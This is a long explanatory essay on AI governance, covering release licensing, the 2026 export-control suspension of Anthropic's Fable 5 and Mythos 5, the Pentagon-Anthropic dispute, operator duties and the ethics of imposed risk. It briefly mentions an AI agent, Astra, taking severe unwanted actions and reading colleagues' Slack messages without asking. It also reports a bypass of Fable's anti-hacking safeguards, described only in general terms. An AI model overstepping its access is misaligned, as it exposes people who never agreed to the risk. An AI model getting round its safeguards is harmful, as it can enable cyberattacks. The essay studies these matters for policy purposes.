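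If the agency could not act on its own view of the risk, it would depend heavily on the evaluator's judgement. An official who thought an evaluator had wrongly passed a model could intervene only by challenging the evaluator's qualifications or independence, or the time or access it had been given. Anthropic would let developers choose their evaluators at first, although it suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones.

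### Should a release need a licence?

A licensing requirement would make developers get approval before releasing a model, rather than leaving the government to find a reason to intervene. This matters most when a release can't be undone, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. Licensing would also keep developers from going ahead with a risky release because most of the harm would fall on other people. But officials would have to tell dangerous models from safe ones, and the rules would have to keep companies and politicians from misusing the process.

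#### Expertise

Amodei accepts the old objection that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs. He opposed detailed rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew which tests would matter, but changed his mind once the risks became clearer. Khan notes that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. She expects its main difficulty will be competing with AI companies for scarce experts, many of whom will have worked for the companies they are judging.

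Assessing frontier developers is demanding, but the United States has only about five, and Khan thinks a government could assess them directly instead of building a private industry to do it. Britain has shown that a state can hire people able to find failures that a developer's own tests miss, but Australia has yet to do so. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to the November plan by asking, "Where are those people in the plan?"

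#### Capture

Companies could influence a licensing agency without bribes or threats, by helping to define what it measures. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on its measures of AI self-improvement. Khan objects that whoever defines that benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's preferences. She would let companies contribute, but have the methods published, have outsiders validate them and leave the final text to the public body.

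Established companies might also welcome rules that new rivals can't afford to follow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's proposal largely protects small companies, because it covers only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. But it would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

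#### Political pressure and the scope of a licence

Dean Ball argues against a single licensing agency partly because AI has so many uses. A drug regulator can assess whether a medicine treats a particular disease safely, but a frontier model can write software, give medical advice and do a company's accounts. Many industries would therefore have a reason to lobby the agency, some to get the model sooner and others to delay a competitor to their own work.

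Anthropic suggests restricting the licence to a few catastrophic risks, which would answer much of this objection, but the restriction might not last. Khan criticises OpenAI's equally narrow definition of safety for leaving out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. These are reasonable concerns, and each could become another condition of release. Conditions can extend as far as political views, as they do in China, where the process that checks for discrimination also enforces political orthodoxy.

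#### Favouritism and concentrated power

An official could damage a company without refusing it a licence, because leading developers are so close together that one of them could lose its lead through an unexplained 60-day delay. Anthropic's safeguards, which include equal treatment and fast judicial review, would help against an openly political refusal, but they would help less if a company decided that pleasing an official was quicker than suing. A fixed deadline would limit officials' leverage. Khan's time-limited extension would also limit it, without letting a model through just because the agency was short of staff.

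Governments also use AI themselves, including for surveillance and war. In the same essay where he calls for a power to block releases, Amodei warns that AI could help a government entrench itself, for example with an automated drone army that obeyed unlawful orders. A state that could keep powerful models from everyone else while using them itself would be especially dangerous. OpenAI's proposed ban on federal use of unevaluated systems would address only part of this problem, because a model could pass a safety evaluation and still serve an abusive government.

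These objections apply more strongly to a general licence for every frontier model than to a power to stop a release on a short list of grounds, subject to a deadline and review by a judge. That narrower power would still come too late for an open-weight model if the evidence for stopping it emerged after publication, so the case for requiring approval in advance is strongest for open-weight models.

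Governments could still intervene in release decisions if legislators refused to create a power for that purpose. Officials alarmed by a model can use powers written for other purposes, which may have no deadline, no list of permitted grounds and no requirement to treat rival developers alike.

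## What happened when the US government stopped a model already on sale?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market using export controls, which Congress wrote for goods and technology that cross borders. One of the models, Claude Fable 5, had been on public sale for three days. This was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

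The dispute concerned misuse, not alignment. Officials feared that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Neither side claimed that the model had acted against its instructions.

### From a voluntary review to an order

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of powerful models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of hacking ability.

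The review covers no other danger, so a model would not qualify just because it often oversteps its limits. A model that hacks well would qualify even if it always obeyed its users. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, including alignment with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

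The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. But it leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so the Commerce Department was still able to use one of them ten days later.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software.

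At 5.21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company would need a licence "until further notice" before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

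On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, saying he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got the model back, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned to customers worldwide the next day.

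Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government", CNA reported. He apparently used "alignment" to mean agreement among officials, not the model's behaviour. The word "approve" is more revealing, because four weeks earlier the president had said he was not requiring approval.

### How the order came about

The letters are well documented. Reuters and Bloomberg News saw the first one, and Anthropic published an account the day it arrived. The events leading up to that letter are less certain.

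Anthropic confirms that the government was prompted to act by a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

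David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly defended the government. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that the company had refused, and that export controls were a last resort. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) presents this account alongside Anthropic's, in which a tester had found a narrow bypass of little importance. Politico also reported that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable. Anthropic's public statements on the affair do not mention such a request.

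An unnamed person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In its statement, Anthropic confirmed the joint testing but did not confirm the approval. If the source is right, the government reversed its approval within three days.

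Neither Sacks nor a person close to Anthropic is neutral, so it remains unclear whether the company had a fair chance to fix the problem first. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick about this on 18 June. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, also asked for the technical evidence, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide.

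### How serious a flaw justifies a withdrawal?

Anthropic accepted that the bypass existed but denied that it mattered much. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company argued that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that withdrawing a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer the same way.

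Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported tests of this claim. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. These results are Anthropic's own, but they are specific enough for others with the Amazon report to check. If they are right, then after Fable was withdrawn, attackers could still use other models to do everything the report had shown it doing.

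Sacks thought the bypass was far more dangerous, and said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". But the government may have had good reason to worry even if Anthropic was right about the flaws. Only the safeguards separated Fable from Mythos, so a serious bypass would have given the public Mythos-level hacking ability. A minor bypass was some evidence that a serious one might exist.

How strongly the Amazon report suggests a serious hole in Fable's safeguards depends on how often good safeguards have minor holes. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious hole, and that testers would find a minor bypass within days in 90 per cent of models with a serious hole and 50 per cent of models without one. The report should then raise the official's estimate to about 17 per cent (0.09 ÷ 0.54). If minor bypasses are equally common in both kinds of model, the report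 should not change the estimate. Anthropic maintains that every safeguard in the industry has minor holes, which is close to this second case.

The official must still decide whether a 17 per cent chance is too high, and the government has never announced what level it would accept. The end of the dispute didn't make this clear either. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Other bypasses may remain, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to eliminate them all. If the government required a model with no bypasses, the Fable that returned in July did not meet that standard, but if it only required a model with no serious bypasses, the original Fable already did by Anthropic's account.

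Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could get hold of it. Officials could then announce in advance what score would justify a withdrawal. But the companies designing the scale could influence how dangerous the flaws in their own models look.

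### The case for intervening

The best defence of the government is that it had to decide quickly, and that a mistaken pause was easier to undo than a successful attack. Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. It said Fable had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Like any developer, it had a conflict of interest in judging its own product. Congress had given officials no power designed for this situation.

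Some critics of the method accept much of this. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, says the result is a de facto licensing system whose requirements nobody knows, not even the administration. Yet he thinks officials are "not at all directionally wrong" to think that catastrophic risks from frontier models call for action.

The pause also had drawbacks. It took Mythos away from organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to improve the safeguards, from using the models. Ball adds that a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale. If that period lasts four months, an 18-day suspension uses up 15 per cent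 of it. He also argues that developers learn to improve their safeguards partly by watching how large numbers of people use a model.

The suspension is easier to justify if Anthropic did refuse to fix the flaw. If officials could have got the new filter by asking for it, the suspension achieved little more than a request would have.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it immediately needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

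Unlike an exported chip, which leaves the country, Fable's trained parameters stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. Customers sent text to the model and received text back. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

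Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests the department might reply that giving someone access to a model could amount to handing over the technology, because a rival can question the model many times and train its own on the answers. This argument would probably fail, according to the essay, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from the program to its source code.

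Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the government's authority more plausible. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could cover a model's answers if they helped someone build hacking tools. This argument supports controlling dangerous answers, but to ban all use by foreigners, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were failing to stop those answers, which was the point in dispute.

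The rule on military intelligence also fit poorly. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for its fear, but knows of no precedent for using that rule against every foreign person in the world. Fable then returned to users worldwide, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. Officials may have restricted access by nationality because the law gave them a way to do so, rather than because nationality was their main concern.

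Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. Bove suggests that open hostility toward the government could have endangered Anthropic's planned share sale. But Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. The general launch followed on 9 July. The government's request to OpenAI is evidence against what some observers suspected, that the government was punishing Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

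The government still treated the two companies differently, sending OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic an order with penalties after its launch. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, thezvi quotes an unnamed source who told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. He also quotes journalists who reported that Sam Altman told his staff the government would approve customers one by one. OpenAI's public statement confirms the request and the shared list, but not individual approval. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

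Any customer can buy a model once it passes a safety standard, but a list of approved customers gives some companies a better tool than their competitors have. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls this an industrial policy without accountability. She notes that about 100 organisations had access under unpublished criteria, and expects researchers and smaller firms to lack the standing to negotiate a place. Starting with organisations that run critical infrastructure makes sense for security, because they can repair their software before attackers get a comparable tool. But the government could publish that priority as a rule and let organisations apply.

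Restricting customer access also slows releases without slowing development, as thezvi points out. OpenAI could keep using GPT-5.6 and working on its successor throughout the two weeks. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's internal tests, which limits on customers would not have affected.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the review framework Trump had ordered was complete by its deadline of 1 August (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but the administration would not publish it. On 4 August officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies present agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

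Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they say it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. Officials from several offices would join each review. During the 30 days, the developer's employees would have limited access to the model, and detailed logs would record who used it.

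If this is accurate, the review would restrict internal deployment, which many earlier proposals left out. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and by then the companies' staff may have been using them for months. The framework also excludes open models, where the case for advance review is strongest because a release can't be undone.

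Advocates of stricter rules and of looser ones both objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a critic of heavy regulation, called the plan a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight, objected to leaving the matter to the national security agencies.

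Officials have some reason for secrecy, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold and keeping the tests secret. Encryption export rules worked this way for decades. Companies could look up the key length that required a licence without learning how the government assessed the product.

She also wants written reasons for every restriction, an appeal to a different authority, and release by default when the time runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power. Release by default has the same weakness as in OpenAI's proposal for CAISI, but written reasons and an appeal don't. Executive Order 14409 requires neither written reasons nor an appeal, and creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

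Developers may decline the review, but since June they have all known that the government might withdraw their models by letter. Customers have even less control. Businesses that had built Fable into their products lost it overnight because of a letter that wasn't sent to them.

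## What say do the organisations and people who use a system have?

Customers can turn down a model that its developer has released, though Fable 5's customers could not stop the government from withdrawing it. Organisations that use a model (its operators) also choose what it does for them, which files and tools it can reach, and which actions need a person's approval. The developer's general release doesn't settle these questions, because the risk depends on the use. A hospital could use the same model to draft its newsletter or to recommend doses for patients, and an error rate that hardly matters in the newsletter could kill people if it applied to the doses.

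The operator knows its own work but usually can't see how the developer trained the model or what went wrong in internal tests. It can make up for some of this by testing the system on its own cases.

### What one hospital learned about a sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model's predictions against 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, including 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis.

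Epic had reported an accuracy score between 0.76 and 0.83. The score is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At Michigan it was 0.63. The model flagged 18 per cent of all stays at the alert threshold the hospital had chosen, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. Only 12 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight to find one. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since it flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics promptly.

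Even a model that performs consistently can be useful in one ward and useless in another. At Michigan, the model flagged 33 per cent of patients with sepsis and gave no alert for 83 per cent of those without it. If those rates held in an intensive care unit where 30 per cent of patients had sepsis, about 45 per cent of alerts would be right. On a ward where 2 per cent had it, only about 4 per cent would be right, so a developer can't report one figure for both.

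Epic objected that the study had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. The study covered one hospital system and a simple scoring model, so its numbers don't apply to today's chatbots, but the case for local testing still does.

Many hospitals now do such tests. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 65 per cent of American hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to do these checks, so patients at poorer hospitals depend more on the developer's figures. Hospitals also have to test again whenever the developer replaces the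 model.

### What European law asks of operators

The EU's AI Act gives operators, which it calls deployers, their own duties when they use a "high-risk" system, such as one that scores borrowers, screens job applicants or sorts emergency patients. Under Article 26, an operator must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also make sure any input data it controls suits the system's purpose. If the operator has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must stop using the system and tell both the developer and the authorities.

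Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some operators to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a system. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They send the results to a regulator but don't need its approval. The article doesn't cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which excludes many diagnostic tools.

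Most of these rules were due to apply to operators from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

An operator can also take on the developer's duties. If a hospital uses a general chatbot to sort emergency patients, a purpose its maker never intended, Article 25 treats the hospital as the provider of a high-risk system. The hospital is then responsible for the risky use it chose, but it may not know enough about the model to meet a developer's obligations.

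### Waivers for American agencies

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, and give people a way to appeal. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model must test it in other ways, such as sending it questions and checking the answers.

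Each agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that the requirement would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency has to report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary, but doesn't need outside permission. An agency that wants to use a system quickly therefore decides for itself whether it can skip the tests, so it has much the same conflict of interest as developers.

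The memorandum exempts national security systems, and the EU's AI Act exempts military uses. When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what an AI model was fit to do, they had only a contract to settle the question.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Its contract terms let it use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of what followed.

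In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

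The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on 24 February 2026, but added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

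Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next day, his under secretary emailed Amodei a new contract draft and told him they were "very close".

The department mainly argued that it could not depend on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. Yet Anthropic can't change or switch off a model once it is running on the department's systems, and it had no technical means of enforcing its two written restrictions. The department and its cloud suppliers also run their own tests before using each new model. Anthropic knew more about how Claude could fail, but only the department could see what its staff asked Claude and how they used it.

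The department did have a practical worry that commanders couldn't run an operation if they had to call Anthropic for exceptions to its limits. According to the department's under secretary, Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could request exceptions this way in real time. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

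### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked his actions in March, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The statute in her case defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that this did not describe Anthropic. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

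The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

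On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open restrictions as such a risk (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

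The majority's reading could reach far beyond Anthropic, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

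For now, both rulings stand. The department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, and in September it expected to finish moving its classified work to other models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Other agencies can still buy from Anthropic. On 1 December the company began offering its hacking model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

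### Whose bar should prevail?

An operator whose standard is stricter than the developer's can choose not to use the system. The Pentagon dispute was a harder case because the developer's standard was the stricter one. Anthropic's two limits also rested on different kinds of claim, so the best answer may differ between them.

Evidence can mostly settle whether Claude can reliably choose targets. In November, the testing company Vals AI showed models satellite photographs of Minab, in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. Asked to mark military targets, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of responses, while OpenAI's models never did, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. American missiles had reportedly hit that school in February, killing more than 150 people. The test covered one site and used a later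 model than those in dispute, but it supports Anthropic's doubts about reliability. It also shows that the company's rules against using Claude for targeting did not stop the model from marking targets. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and promised more safeguards.

Evidence can't settle how much surveillance a country should allow. Hegseth had a point that elected leaders, not a company's executives, should make that choice for the public. But "all lawful uses" let the department interpret the law itself, often in secret, and Amodei complained that the law had not caught up with the technology.

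The most workable rule is that both sides must agree to a use before it goes ahead, and either can walk away. A developer then can't impose its limits on a government that can buy elsewhere, and a government can't make a developer supply a model for a job the developer considers unsafe. Judge Lin's ruling left the department free to choose its suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The parties should settle any limits in advance so that nobody has to consult a supplier during a battle.

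This rule protects the developer's conscience more than the public, because the operator can move to a less cautious supplier. It would also work badly if only one company made a good enough model, because that company's refusal would amount to a veto. The limits may be less of an obstacle than the dispute suggested. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the contracts are as strict as that sounds, the department agreed to much of what it had refused Anthropic. But Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

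### Does accepting the terms count as consent?

A person who signs up for a chatbot can only accept or decline its long terms of service, whereas the Pentagon could negotiate with Anthropic for months over a few words. In medical ethics, consent is informed only if people learn the important risks, understand them and are free to refuse. Clicking "accept" rarely meets the first two conditions.

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, tested how people treat such documents by asking 543 students to join an invented social network. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 93 per cent agreed to them. Nearly all missed a clause that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. The students had less at stake than someone giving an AI agent access to their email, so they may have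 been unusually careless, but few people read 15 minutes of legal text for any product.

Even users who read the terms of service carefully wouldn't learn much about the risk. The terms typically include a warning that answers may be wrong and limit what the company owes if they are. In 2025, OpenAI's American consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or a year's payments, whichever was greater. The useful information, such as how often Astra took severe, unwanted actions in OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, is in system cards, which few customers open. A developer could show that rate, with a plain example, when a user is about to give the model access to files or messages. People tend to click through repeated warnings, so the notice would work best if it appeared only for permissions that could lead to serious damage.

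Even a well-informed user can accept a risk only for themselves. When Astra read Slack messages without asking, it may have exposed colleagues who had not agreed to the risk.

### When somebody else chooses the system

Refusing is harder for people whose employer has chosen the system. An employee who won't use the company's coding agent may risk their job. European data protection authorities consider employees' consent to data processing rarely valid for the same reason. The EU's AI Act will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it doesn't let workers refuse.

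Workers have had more influence when they negotiated as a group. German employers need the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before they introduce technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. In the United States, the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract barred Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI. Both arrangements give workers a power to refuse that an individual employee lacks.

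People who depend on a public service can't switch to another provider, so someone applying for a disability benefit has to accept whatever system the agency uses or go without. The 2024 version of the American rules required agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of some AI decisions and have a human decide instead. Its replacement, M-25-21, dropped that requirement but kept the right to appeal. An appeal can help only people who realise that the decision was wrong, and they may have to manage without the money while they wait.

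## May the risk of failure be imposed on people who never agreed to it?

Users can accept a system's risks for themselves but not for strangers, yet people impose risks on strangers all the time. Someone who drives to work exposes every pedestrian on the route to a tiny risk of death without asking them. If each pedestrian had an absolute right to refuse, nobody could drive and much of ordinary life would stop, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. But if consent didn't matter at all, a company could put a few people in serious danger whenever enough customers gained a little from it.

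### Rights, thresholds and compensation

One way out is to say that a right against harm does not apply when the risk is small enough. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* objects that nobody has found a credible way to derive the limit, and that a fixed limit ignores why the risk is taken. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a bystander seems acceptable for an ambulance on a call but not for two friends racing each other. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines this reply and another, that people may override a right if they compensate its holder. Holm finds serious practical problems in both and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless somebody can justify a limit.

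Robert Nozick, a libertarian who thought that rights strictly limit what people may do to one another, could not find a principled threshold either. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he considered a limit on expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. But the libertarian tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so the limit would have to be a penny or less. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion risk of death already has an expected harm of a penny, so a limit that low would ban almost everything.

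He then listed three ways to treat a risky act:

1. Ban it and punish anyone who does it, even if it turns out to harm nobody.
2. Allow it if whoever does it compensates the people it actually harms.
3. Allow it if whoever does it compensates everyone exposed to the risk, harmed or not.

Nozick had several reasons not to allow every harmful act that comes with compensation. People would fear some acts even if they knew they would be paid, as a man would if he heard that his arm might be broken next month for $2,000. Compensation after the fact also leaves the victim no better off than before, whereas someone who could have refused might have bargained for a share of the profit. And money can't make up for some injuries. But a ban on everything without prior consent would sacrifice valuable activities whose victims nobody can identify in advance. AI releases are often like this, since a developer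 can't ask permission from the unknown owner of a website that its agent might damage.

A ban also burdens the person who wanted to take the risk. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that a rights-based ethics must count the rights of risk-takers as well as those of the people they expose. Nozick gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive, though she might never have hurt anyone. He suggests that the people made safer by the ban may owe her something for her taxi fares. But he denies that a factory's neighbours owe its owner anything when he has to stop a dangerous production process. A developer that has to hold back a model is much more like the factory owner, so on this reasoning the public would not owe it compensation for lost revenue.

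### Who gets the benefits?

Cost-benefit analysis avoids paralysis by adding up everyone's gains and losses. The 3 per cent bar in the earlier example of a developer's release decision came from this method. But the total doesn't depend on who gains and who loses. Suppose an AI service saves each of its 10 million customers $20 and will kill one person who isn't a customer. At $10 million per death, the benefits are 20 times the cost, even if everybody knows beforehand who will die.

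Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, starts instead from each person's right not to face risks that others impose. He thinks a fair social system of risk-taking can override that right, but only if it benefits the person exposed. Traffic arguably meets this condition, since pedestrians also ride in ambulances and receive deliveries, but the AI service in the example does not, because the person it kills gets nothing from it.

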